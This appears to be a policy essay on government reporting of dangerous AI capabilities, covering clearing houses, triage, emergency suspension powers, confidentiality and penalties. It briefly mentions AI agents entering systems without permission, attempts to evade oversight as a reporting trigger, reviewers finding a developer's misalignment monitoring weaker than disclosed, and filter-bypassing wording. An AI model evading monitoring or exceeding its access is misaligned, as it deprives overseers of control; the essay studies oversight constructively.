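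They also suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might directly receive the reports in their fields. Gailmard and colleagues prefer a single office that collects every report and distributes it securely to specialist agencies. The single office seems better for AI because a developer should not have to decide which agency is responsible before giving a warning. One model may also have several dangerous abilities, in which case separate agencies might each see only part of the problem.

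### A clearing house that warns defenders

The other proposal focuses on the people who can protect potential targets. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describe a process with three roles. "Finders" discover evidence that a model has a capability with both useful and dangerous applications. A "coordinator" receives the evidence through compulsory or voluntary reports and passes the noteworthy ones to "defenders", the government agencies and companies that can analyse the danger further and respond to it. The purpose is to give defenders as much time as possible before somebody misuses the capability.

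The idea resembles a long-standing practice in computer security. In 1988 the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, severely disrupted the early internet, including computers at military sites and universities. In response, the government helped Carnegie Mellon University set up a coordination centre, which still works with researchers and software companies to fix flaws before anyone publishes them.

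For the water-plant model, the clearing house would send the technical details to the software makers, tell plant operators which machines to disconnect until a repair was ready, and ask other developers to run the same test. For a model that could help someone make a pathogen, the defenders would include health agencies and companies that make DNA to order.

A clearing house for dangerous capabilities would also have less leverage than a researcher who finds a software flaw. The researcher often sets a date for publishing the flaw, which pushes a slow company to fix it. A clearing house could rarely threaten to publish the details of a dangerous capability, because attackers would benefit too. It would need another way to make defenders act, such as reporting slow ones to the agency that regulates them.

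A single office could run both systems. It would send developers the information about risks and safeguards that Kolt and colleagues want them to share, and send each group of defenders the details it needs. H.R. 9477 comes closest to allowing this, since the Secretary could use reports to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk. That wording arguably lets the Secretary warn a software company, but the bill should require the warning.

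### From report to response

Whoever receives the reports needs a way to sort them. Doctors call this triage, and for AI reports it would have five stages.

The office's first job is intake. It receives the water-plant developer's report through a secure form, records the time and checks that nothing essential is missing. It should also acknowledge the report so that nobody can later dispute when it arrived.

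Officials then verify the report by reading the record of the successful attack, asking about possible errors in the test and, if they have access to the model, repeating a few attempts. A developer has little reason to invent a danger in its own model, so its report may need less checking than an anonymous message from the public. If the public can already use the model, officials should warn the software makers while still verifying the report.

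They then rate how serious the finding is. The FDA sorts side effects by how badly they hurt the patient, whether anyone expected them and whether the drug caused them. An AI office could consider how much harm the capability might cause, how many people can use the model and how long defenders would need to prepare. A capability that could kill thousands is less urgent in a model confined to one laboratory than in a public chatbot.

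The rating determines who receives the notice and how quickly. An urgent cyber finding might go to the software makers and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, within hours, while a minor one could wait for a monthly summary.

The last stage is follow-up, which is easy to neglect because the office may think its job is done once it has forwarded the warning. Somebody has to check that the software makers have repaired the flaws, that the plants have installed the repairs and that the developer's safeguards still work. The FRONTIER Act would help by letting the Under Secretary require a very large developer to obtain a new assessment from its independent verifier after an incident.

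### Missing reports and useless ones

Medical regulators have decades of experience with these problems. More than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine sold without any safety testing. Congress responded in 1938 by making manufacturers provide evidence that new drugs were safe. Since 1962, companies have had to report harmful reactions to the FDA, while doctors and patients may report them voluntarily.

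Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that, in the median study, 94 per cent of drug side effects never reached the reporting system. A doctor may be too busy to file a report, or may not realise that the drug caused the illness. AI users will also have trouble recognising a problem. Someone whose software agent opens an unfamiliar account may assume that the agent needed it for its work.

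Regulators have partly made up for missing reports by looking for harm themselves. The Vaccine Safety Datalink continuously analyses data from health care providers. Since 1998, university researchers in the RADAR project have investigated individual cases and found harmful reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that clinical trials had missed. According to Gailmard and colleagues, RADAR found such reactions faster than the FDA did alone. An AI office could similarly pay outside researchers to test models, as the UK already does through its AI Security Institute.

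The reports that do arrive can also mislead. Suppose an office receives 100 reports about one model's agents entering systems without permission, and 20 about another's. If the first model carried out a billion tasks and the second only 10 million, the second model's rate is 20 times higher. An office that compares only the number of reports could investigate the wrong company, so developers should include usage figures.

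### How a wider trigger changes the workload

This example shows how the choice of trigger affects the office. Suppose developers make 40 discoveries a year that officials would want to act on, and an initial review takes seven hours, the staff time EPA allows for a chemical notice. Apart from the seven hours, the figures here and in the table are invented.

| Trigger | Reports a year | Serious findings among them | Share that are serious | Hours to review them all |
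|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: injuries and major damage | 5 | 4 | 80% | 35 |
| Medium: listed capabilities and the worst alignment failures | 150 | 30 | 20% | 1,050 |
| Wide: the same, plus any attempt to evade oversight | 7,600 | 38 | 0.5% | 53,200 |

Under the narrow trigger, officials receive almost no irrelevant reports, but they miss 36 of the 40 serious findings. The wide trigger brings in nearly all 40, but an office with five reviewers who each work 1,600 hours a year has 8,000 hours, enough for only about 1,140 reports. If the reviewers took reports in random order, they would reach about six serious findings, compared with 30 under the medium trigger.

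A quick first sort could make the wide trigger workable. Suppose it takes 15 minutes per report, catches 90 per cent of the serious findings and wrongly passes 5 per cent of the rest. Sorting would take 1,900 hours and leave about 412 reports, which would take about 2,900 more hours to review. The office would find 34 serious cases and have hours left over. But if the first sort caught only half of the serious findings, the office would find 19, fewer than under the medium trigger.

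A new office won't know how well it sorts reports, so it should start with the medium trigger. It could check its sorting by fully reviewing a random sample of the reports it set aside, and widen the trigger if it finds few mistakes. The FDA expanded its Sentinel drug-monitoring programme similarly, starting with a narrow set of harmful events and adding more as the system matured.

### Whether the office would achieve anything

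An office without experts or legal authority may store the reports it receives without acting on them. Two EPA scientists described much the same thing happening to chemical notices. Reporting could even do harm if a developer later defended a dangerous release by pointing out that the government had known about it and had not objected.

One reply is that a warning can work without an order behind it. In 2022, CISA began a pilot programme to warn organisations about flaws in their computer systems. Its warnings to more than 7,600 organisations led to the repair or containment of over 3 million flaws, according to agency figures cited by Gailmard and colleagues. Most organisations presumably want to fix a flaw once they know about it. This is encouraging for the water plants, but a developer told to delay a profitable model has a much stronger reason to refuse. CISA also had a budget of just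 under $3 billion, about 300 times that of the U.S. AI Safety Institute in 2024.

Gailmard and colleagues also point out that some regulators already have the powers they need. The FDA can act against an unsafe medical device that contains AI, and the highway safety agency can do the same for an unsafe car. A central office with no powers of its own could send them the evidence. But many dangerous capabilities first appear in general-purpose models that developers have not yet released, and none of these agencies has clear authority over those models.

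Finally, legislators could learn from the reports which powers are missing. That is a good reason to start collecting reports early, but doing so would not help with a danger that arrived before the legislature acted.

These replies justify a reporting duty even for a weak office, provided that someone can check whether the office is doing its work. The law could give officials five working days to record how serious each report is, whom they have warned and, if they took no further action, why. An inspector or a congressional committee could then check those records. If a legislature won't pay for enough reviewers, it should choose a narrower trigger for reporting.

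### The power to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed plan for government action in an emergency. If the Secretary of Commerce found that a model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. An order could cover the whole model or only certain users or purposes. It would normally also cover modified versions and new models trained largely on the original's output.

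The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally have a chance to respond and fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step if there was no time.

Suppose the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March 2027. The developer would have until 11 March to request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. If the developer requested the hearing on the last day, the decision would be due by 10 April. The provisional order would lapse by 15 April unless the Secretary replaced it with a final one. A final order issued on 10 April would last until 9 July, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

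The developer could not challenge the provisional order in court until the Secretary issued the final order, unless it argued that the law or the Secretary's authority was unconstitutional. A mistaken order could cost a company about six weeks of sales. The delay is hard on the company but defensible for a model that might cause mass deaths, since a judge with no technical staff could otherwise lift the order within days. The bill also requires the Secretary to notify congressional committees within three days of issuing an order, and to publish final orders with sensitive details removed.

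A greater concern is the bill's loose definition of "imminent", which would let the Secretary suspend a model even if no attack was close. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary, who leads the technical work, but could overrule them. An administration could use such a broad power against a company it disliked. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the procedure would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on these grounds. That would at least stop an administration from avoiding the bill's safeguards.

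An order would also come too late for a model whose weights were already public. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and people knowingly working with them, but anyone else who had downloaded the model could keep using it.

The two federal bills have opposite weaknesses. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary suspend a model because of what it could do, but its incident rules would not require the developer to report that capability, so the Secretary might learn of it late or not at all. H.R. 9477 would give the Secretary prompt reports of dangerous capabilities but no power to stop the model. Congress could fix both weaknesses by adding H.R. 9477's capability trigger to the FRONTIER Act and defining "imminent" more narrowly.

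### California's first year

California has the only American system already in use. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the Office of Emergency Services to send the legislature, by 1 January 2027, its first annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. That report should give the first official indication of how much developers have disclosed. If it shows very few incidents, legislators will have to work out whether little went wrong or whether the definition of an incident excluded most of the problems, as it excluded the Hugging Face attack.

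SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and on public bodies to check what the companies say. The checking is currently weak because the Office of Emergency Services cannot demand a follow-up to an incident report. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and 11 others, names the sorting of incident information as one of the early choices that will affect how California manages AI risk for years. It also argues that the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

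The office is at least gaining some expertise, since one of the Carnegie report's writers has joined it. But another writer has gone to Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has gone to OpenAI. Any government office that wants to understand reports of dangerous capabilities will have to compete with such companies for staff.

On 18 November, eight days after the Carnegie report came out, the state's Government Operations Agency recommended much stronger powers. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the proposals include wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development and authority for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The agency also wants developers to have verified plans for containing their models and shutting them down. Without such plans, a shutdown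 order might be hard to carry out quickly. Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of the Kolt proposal, was one of the four outside experts who advised the agency.

These are still recommendations, and the July text of the FRONTIER Act could block the ones on incident reporting and independent testing. But emergency shutdowns are not on the Act's list of subjects that states may not regulate, so California might be able to order a developer to switch off a dangerous model. To learn that the model was dangerous, though, the state would need its attorney general to opt in to federal reports.

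## Keeping hazardous details confidential

A developer can tell officials everything about a dangerous capability without revealing the method to attackers. Existing laws and bills mostly allow this, but they don't distinguish between three reasons for secrecy: a detail might help an attacker, help a competitor, or embarrass the developer. Danger to the public can justify hiding a detail from almost everybody. Competition can justify hiding how a developer built its model, while embarrassment justifies very little secrecy. None of these is a good reason to hide a safety finding from the office that receives the reports.

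### Three reasons for secrecy

An information hazard is true information that could help someone cause harm if it spread. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined the term in 2011, distinguished several kinds. Specific data can be hazardous, such as the steps of a working attack on a water plant, and so can drawing attention to something. Naming a model that can attack water plants shows attackers where to start if the public can already use it, but helps them very little if only the developer's staff can. A sentence naming the model may therefore be safe when written and become dangerous once the developer releases the model.

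Hazardous details should go only to the people who need them to reduce the danger.

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, such as a training method. A developer can reasonably keep it from rivals, and therefore from the public, but not from officials who are bound to protect it. Section 14 of TSCA, an American chemicals law, as amended by Congress in 2016, lets companies keep manufacturing processes confidential but generally not health and safety studies. An AI law could likewise let a developer keep its training methods confidential, but not how often the model broke into the replica plant.

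Embarrassment and fear of lawsuits are the weakest reasons for keeping details confidential. Breach laws work partly by embarrassing companies, so a law that spared developers all embarrassment would lose some of its effect. A developer can still fairly keep its lawyers' advice private, and it may need a few days to check its facts before making a public statement.

The three reasons often apply to a single paragraph. Suppose a developer's filter failed to block help with attacks because staff had not updated it for six weeks. The wording that got past the filter is an information hazard, the filter's design may be a trade secret, and the six-week delay is embarrassing. The developer should remove the wording and the design from the public version but still disclose the delay.

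### What the laws and bills protect

| Law or bill | Protection from public-records requests | Limits inside government | Information for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Full exemption under California law | Need-to-know access for reports on internal use | Yearly anonymised summary from January 2027 |
| H.R. 9477 | Full exemption under federal, state and local law | Procedures that the Secretary of Commerce would write | None required |
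| FRONTIER Act | Express exemption only for independent verifiers' assessments | Need-to-know access for incident and internal-use reports | Yearly anonymised summary from January 2028; redacted safety documents |

SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models, and whistleblowers' reports from the California Public Records Act, under which anyone can normally request government documents. The exemption applies even to reports that contain nothing hazardous or commercially valuable.

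The public gets the yearly summary instead, and the Office of Emergency Services must remove anything from it that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It is hard to keep developers anonymous when so few companies build frontier models. If the office reviewed only two incidents in a year, any useful description would probably identify the developers, and researchers would learn almost nothing from a summary vague enough to protect them.

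California's officials may pass incident reports to other parts of government after they "strongly consider" the same risks, but the law does not list the internal-use summaries among the reports they may share. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, because those summaries may contain the earliest signs of a national security problem, which the federal government is better placed to handle. They point out that the EU can share more widely. Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with foreign authorities that have signed confidentiality agreements.

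H.R. 9477, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, has the strongest protections, which still apply if the Secretary of Commerce shares a report with another agency. The bill also preserves legal privilege. Without that provision, a company that included its lawyer's analysis in a report would risk having to hand it to opponents in court, so it would have a reason to leave the analysis out. But the bill does not require any public summary, so the public might never learn how many reports the Secretary had received.

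The July text of the FRONTIER Act, published by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, expressly exempts only the independent verifiers' assessments from the federal Freedom of Information Act, not incident reports. Commerce could try to withhold an incident report as confidential business information or classify it, but the federal law has no general exemption for information that is simply dangerous. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let the Navy withhold maps of explosives stored at a base in Washington State under an exemption for personnel rules.

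The Act would also send reports to state attorneys general who opted in, without exempting those reports from state records laws. A records request denied at the federal level might therefore succeed in a state. H.R. 9477's exemption would close both gaps, and would preferably be combined with the FRONTIER Act's yearly summary.

### How CIRCIA protects cyber-incident reports

H.R. 9477 closely resembles the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022. CIRCIA requires organisations such as power companies and hospitals to tell the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, about a serious cyber incident within 72 hours and about a ransom payment within 24 hours. It exempts the reports from federal, state and local public records laws, and preserves legal privilege and trade secret protection. Like H.R. 9477, it restricts the use of reports against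 the companies that file them.

Three of CIRCIA's other provisions would improve the AI bills:

- CISA must review each report immediately and, where it can help, quickly send other organisations anonymised warnings and defensive advice.
- CISA must publish anonymised findings every quarter, not once a year.
- CISA must store the reports to at least the federal "moderate" security standard. The government reserves its "high" standard for systems whose loss could have a "severe or catastrophic" effect, which would suit a collection of notes on dangerous capabilities better.

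Companies don't have to file CIRCIA reports until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA published a draft in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version and moved its target to May 2026. Companies objected that the draft covered too many organisations, about 316,000 by CISA's estimate, so the final rule may differ. A drafter should check whether CISA has issued it before copying any details.

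### Coordinated disclosure of software flaws

Security researchers have a routine for handling dangerous details, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maker, or to a coordinator such as the centre at Carnegie Mellon.
2. The maker confirms the flaw, and the finder observes an embargo, a period without publication. Carnegie Mellon's centre normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws, allows 90.
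3. The maker writes a fix and releases it to customers.
4. The finder publishes the details. Project Zero normally waits 30 days after a fix so that customers have time to install it.

An embargo can fail even when everybody keeps the secret, because outsiders may work out the details themselves. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that translates website names into network addresses. Software makers met privately in March and released their fixes together on 8 July. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate about the details for a month, but one of them worked out the flaw in less than two weeks from knowing that it existed and roughly where it was.

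When a model finds a flaw in water-plant software, the developer can report it to the company that makes the product and publish it after the fix. This routine works well for individual flaws but badly for the model's ability to find them, because there is no fix to wait for. The developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model, but neither removes the ability from a rival's model. The best downloadable models recently lagged closed ones by four to five months on AISI's cyber tasks. If that lag held, an embargo might give water plants a few months to prepare.

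Some details would never become safe to publish. Once a software maker repairs a flaw, a description of it is mostly of historical interest, but a method of making a pathogen stays dangerous. A law should therefore set a date to review each hazardous detail rather than a date to publish it.

The developer also both builds the model and finds the dangerous capability, so no outsider is pressing it to act unless it reports to someone. Since 2025, Project Zero has published a notice within about a week of reporting a software flaw. The notice gives the names of the maker and the product, the date of the report and the date the embargo ends, but no technical details. An AI office could partly remedy the lack of outside pressure by publishing a similar entry for each capability report, leaving out the model's name if naming it would help attackers.

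### When a model finds a weakness in encryption

Some discoveries don't fit this routine well because they concern mathematics rather than a particular product. For example, an AI model might find a new attack on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers.

The attack in this invented case is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows much more slowly than exponentially as the problem gets bigger. For a problem of size 1,000, a typical exponential method takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰¹, while a typical quasi-polynomial one takes about 10³⁰. That is still far too many for any computer, but later researchers may reduce it further.

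Before publishing, the developer could show the attack in confidence to a few outside cryptographers and to NIST, the US standards agency, whose ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards rely on lattices. These reviewers could check whether the attack breaks either standard and whether organisations need to change their plans.

If the attack broke neither, publishing it would probably be right. Criminals without a powerful quantum computer could do little with it, and outsiders could check the mathematics and look for improvements before anyone depended more heavily on the weaker systems. But unlike a capability, a published algorithm can be used without the model that found it, so withdrawing the model would not stop people from using it.

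The decision would be harder if the model found a way to use ordinary computers to break an encryption method that banks and hospitals use. Officials could urge organisations to switch to another method without revealing the flaw, but the public would then not know the reason for the advice.

That may be the best option while vulnerable systems are still running, since replacing encryption across a large organisation can take years. But a hospital can't tell from such a warning which of its systems to replace first, and outside cryptographers can't judge whether the officials are exaggerating. Other researchers also learn from the warning that there is something to find, so the secret may not last long, as in 2008.

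### One finding, three notices

Suppose a developer's unreleased model breaks into the replica water plant in seven of 50 attempts. As in the earlier example, the first success occurs on 1 February 2027, replication on 5 February and confirmation on 10 February. The developer could divide the information among three documents.

| Field | Public statement | Regulator's report | Restricted annex |
|---|---|---|---|
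| Model | Developer's name; "an unreleased model" | Exact model and version | Reference number linking it to the report |
| Capability | Can attack some industrial control systems | Broke into a replica water plant without human help | Affected products and each step of the attack |
| Dates | February 2027 | 1, 5 and, once known, 10 February | Times in the test logs |
| Results | Seven successes in 50 attempts | The same, with cost, time and tools | Full records of all 50 attempts |
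| Access | Developer's staff only | Number of staff and outside testers | Access logs |
| Safeguards | Release postponed | Each safeguard and how well it worked | Wording that got past a safeguard |
| Action for others | Install updates from software suppliers | Which suppliers the developer has warned, and when | Repair advice for each product |
| Omissions | What is missing, and why | Passages that are trade secrets | Date for reviewing each detail |
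| Readers | Anyone | Officials who need it | Named technical reviewers; each supplier sees only its own part |

The developer would send its report to the regulator by 8 February, under a 72-hour rule that started with the replication, and add the committee's decision later. It would give the software suppliers their parts of the annex at the same time. It could delay the public statement until the suppliers had released their fixes, but for no more than 90 days, so the statement would be due by 9 May.

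The public statement includes the success rate because outsiders can't judge the danger without it, and it does not help anyone carry out an attack. The figure of seven in 50 should stay even if the developer objects that it makes its model look alarming, because embarrassment does not justify confidentiality.

If the public could already use the model, the statement should probably leave out the developer's name until new safeguards were working. If the model could help someone make a pathogen, the annex would contain dangerous instructions, so far fewer people should read it. DNA suppliers would need to know which orders to look for, but not what a customer could do with them.

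### What outsiders lose

Public versions of safety documents can mislead readers even when every sentence is true. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models and lets outside evaluators read fuller versions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything because some information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company has begun giving a team from the evaluation group METR access similar to an employee's.

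METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the internal version of the August 2026 report. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against its intentions was low. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

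Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages from it, but Jurkovic and colleagues report that it did neither. The public therefore knows that the examples changed the reviewers' minds, but not what the examples were. An account of what a monitoring system misses could help someone evade it, so there may be a good safety reason for withholding the examples. Such an account would also embarrass the company, and readers can't tell whether the examples were withheld for safety or to avoid embarrassment.

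A second case is Anthropic's estimate of how much AI is speeding up its own research. In the public version of its August report, the company described the speedup as "not yet" a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was accurate, but it hid how close the estimate was to 2 and how unsure the company was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

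In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR, argues that evaluators should publish as much evidence as possible, not only their verdicts. Cotra gives three reasons. Developers learn about each other's safeguards mainly from public documents, because sharing this information privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. Publication also lets scientists outside the industry, who gain less from rapid development, take part in setting standards. Finally, it lets readers judge whether an evaluator did a good job or went easy on the company.

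Cotra accepts that companies need some redactions. METR's own report on the Hugging Face attack left out the prompts it had used in its analysis. But the response to that attack also supports the case for openness. Arnold and Llerena observe that within days, academics, sceptics and employees of rival companies, most of them outside government, were asking useful questions about it in public.

### Redacting too much

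A company that chooses its own redactions will tend to make too many, because leaking a secret would harm the company, while an unnecessary redaction harms readers, who can't see what they are missing.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. It described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is partly commercial, since rivals would benefit from the information, but it may also be about safety for a company that wants AI development to slow down. Even a reader who trusts the company can't tell how much each motive contributed.

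METR had negotiated the useful right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. A similar table would be a reasonable minimum for any redacted safety document.

SB 53 requires developers to describe and justify redactions in the safety documents they publish, and to keep the redacted text for five years. It doesn't require them to send that text to the state. The FRONTIER Act would also require them to send an unredacted copy to the Under Secretary of Commerce. Officials could then compare the two versions, as METR did with Anthropic's report.

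The Act has a procedure for challenging redactions too, but it covers only the independent verifiers' assessments. The Under Secretary, the U.S. Attorney General or a state attorney general who had opted in could request a review, and the Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide. A drafter should extend this procedure to the other published documents and let outside researchers request reviews. A drafter could also borrow a check from TSCA, under which many confidentiality claims expire after ten years unless the company justifies them again. AI changes so fast that 12 months would be a better period.

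### A store worth stealing

An office that collects detailed reports on dangerous capabilities becomes an obvious target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March somebody stole one of its digital keys and used it to run up charges on publicly available AI models. In May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

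Government agencies can be breached too. In January 2024, intruders got into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments. CISA warned the plants that the intruders might have copied these documents, though it found no evidence that they had.

The risk of a leak rises with the number of organisations that hold a copy. If each had a 1 per cent chance of leaking a report in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10 per cent with ten organisations and 63 per cent with a hundred. This is a reason to send the annex to very few people, even if the regulator's report needs to circulate widely within government.

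Officials may not need their own copy of the most dangerous details. The FRONTIER Act would let developers require auditors to read sensitive material on the company's premises and restrict their note-taking. An AI office could inspect the annex about a pathogen in the same way. The developer might later alter the document, so it should give the office a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone edits even one character. The office could use the code at any later inspection to check that it was reading the original, and anyone who stole the code would learn nothing from it.

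## Penalties, legal protection and the incentive not to test

A duty to report dangerous capabilities gives developers a reason not to look for them, because a developer that runs no tests has nothing to report. Heavy penalties discourage developers from hiding what they find, but they also make testing a greater financial risk. A reporting law therefore also needs to require some tests, and someone outside the company needs to check them.

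### Why a company might prefer not to know

Polinsky and Shavell analysed this problem for consumer products in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010). In their theory, a company doesn't know how much harm its product will cause, but can pay for a test to find out. Buyers pay less for a product they expect to hurt them.

An example with invented numbers shows how the theory works. Twelve companies each sell a different product. Half of the products cause $2 of harm per sale on average and half cause $6, and nobody can tell which without a test. If buyers expect harm of h dollars per sale, a company makes a profit of (10 − h)²/4 million dollars. That is $16 million if buyers know the harm is $2, $4 million if they know it is $6, and $9 million if they expect the average of $4.

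Suppose companies must publish whatever they find. A company that tests has an even chance of earning $16 million or $4 million, an average of $10 million, while a company that doesn't test earns $9 million. The test is worth $1 million to the company, which will skip it if it costs more.

Now suppose disclosure is voluntary and eight of the twelve companies test. The four with good results announce them. The four with bad results stay silent, and buyers can't distinguish them from the four that never tested. Buyers therefore expect $5 of harm from any silent company, the average for all eight, and each silent company earns $6.25 million. A company that tests now earns either $16 million or $6.25 million, which averages almost $4.9 million more than an untested company earns. Companies will pay nearly five times as much to test, because they can keep a bad result secret.

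Polinsky and Shavell prove that, in their model, a test is always worth more to a company when disclosure is voluntary than when it is mandatory. Whether voluntary disclosure is also better for society depends on the numbers in each case. Companies learn more about their products under voluntary disclosure but tell buyers only the good news, while a duty to disclose gives buyers everything the companies know, which is less. In the example, voluntary disclosure would tell buyers about four safe products and no dangerous ones.

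### What liability changes

These results assume that companies never pay for the harm they cause. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took less care in making the product than the law requires. In the theory, every company takes exactly the required care, so none pays and the results still hold.

Under strict liability, a company pays for all the harm its product does, however careful it was. Buyers stop worrying about the risk because the company will compensate them, so a duty to disclose makes no difference. Companies still have a reason to test, because a company that expects large claims can raise its price. If customers can reduce the danger themselves, for example by taking a drug with food, the company may want to publish a bad result, because it pays less compensation when customers are careful.

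### How well the theory fits AI

The theory assumes that a product harms the people who buy it, but dangerous capabilities mostly harm other people. A business that wants a model to find flaws in its own software won't be put off by news that the model could attack a water plant, and may take it as a sign that the model is good at finding flaws. A bad test result therefore loses an AI developer fewer sales than it would lose a drug company. But it may still lead to a delayed release, lawsuits and new restrictions, so the developer has a reason not to test.

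Developers will run some of these tests whatever the law requires. Customers want models that can find software flaws, so developers need to measure that ability to know what they are selling. Developers are more likely to skip tests of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, because few customers would pay extra for that ability.

The theory's case for voluntary disclosure is also weaker for AI. Voluntary disclosure makes more good results public, but officials who want to prevent an attack need to know about the bad ones. On the other hand, Polinsky and Shavell assume that a company decides how carefully to make its product before testing it. An AI developer can add safeguards after a bad result, even if it keeps the result secret, so skipping a test may do more harm than the theory implies.

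Strict liability would not solve the problem either. If a model contributed to thousands of deaths, its developer might be unable to pay the damages, and victims might never learn which model an attacker had used.

### Audits and sanctions

A duty to disclose works only if officials can discover what a company knows. *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) analyses how often officials would have to check, and how heavily they would have to punish, to get companies to report their breaches.

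In their theory, a company that suffers a breach detects it 80 per cent of the time and then decides whether to report it. Reporting has a disclosure cost, D, which includes paperwork and lost reputation. Officials audit companies at random with probability a, and every audit finds any unreported breach. The company then has to pay the disclosure cost anyway, plus a sanction, S. Hiding the breach therefore costs a × (D + S) on average, and the company will report if that is at least as much as D. This gives a minimum audit probability:

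a ≥ D / (D + S)

If disclosure costs $50 million and the chance of an audit is 20 per cent, the sanction has to be at least $200 million to make disclosure worthwhile. No sanction is large enough if officials never audit anyone.

In this theory, audits can't distinguish a company that hid a breach from one that never noticed it, so both face the penalty. That is unfair to an honest company, but it also means a company gains nothing by not looking. A second paper, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015), predicts that companies with a duty to report will spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them.

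This appears to contradict Polinsky and Shavell only because the two theories assume different rules. Polinsky and Shavell assume that companies have to disclose only what they know, while Laube and Böhme assume that companies are also penalized for what they missed. AI reporting laws are closer to Polinsky and Shavell's rule, because the duty to report begins when a developer discovers or reasonably believes something. A developer that hasn't tested its model for help with pathogens can truthfully say that it had no such belief.

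Laube and Böhme doubt that reporting breaches to authorities is worth its cost, partly because it requires so many audits. If disclosing a breach costs a company as much as the sanction for hiding it, officials have to audit half of all companies. Germany had about 80,000 companies with more than 50 employees in 2012, so a law covering all of them would have required 40,000 audits. This objection hardly applies to AI, because officials could audit every developer of frontier models each year. In theory, the case for reporting is also stronger when one company's problem is likely to spread to others and officials are good at passing on warnings. The first condition fits AI well, since rival models often gain the same abilities within months.

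### What it would cost to hide a finding

The penalties in the AI laws and bills differ mainly in whether they grow with time. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller developers also have to report incidents under the law, but only large ones face these penalties. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Both federal bills set a maximum penalty per violation and count each day as a separate violation. The maximum is $1 million in the July text of the FRONTIER Act on Congresswoman Lori Trahan's website, and $2 million in H.R. 9477, the U.S. House bill with a capability trigger.

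Suppose a developer finds a reportable capability and does not report it for 180 days after the deadline. Reporting would have cost it $50 million, mostly because of a delayed launch, and officials have a 20 per cent chance of catching the developer. If they do, it pays the maximum penalty and also bears the $50 million cost.

| Penalty | Maximum after 180 days | Expected penalty | Expected cost of hiding, including disclosure if caught |
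|---|---|---|---|
| One violation at $1 million (SB 53; first violation under the RAISE Act) | $1 million | $0.2 million | $10.2 million |
| One violation at $3 million (later violations under the RAISE Act) | $3 million | $0.6 million | $10.6 million |
| $1 million a day (FRONTIER Act) | $180 million | $36 million | $46 million |
| $2 million a day (H.R. 9477) | $360 million | $72 million | $82 million |

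A developer that cared only about money would report under H.R. 9477 and hide the finding under the other three. With a single $1 million penalty, it would report only if its chance of being caught was at least 98 per cent. That threshold falls to 22 per cent under the FRONTIER Act and 12 per cent under H.R. 9477. Managers also care about their reputations and public safety, so many of them would report under any of these laws.

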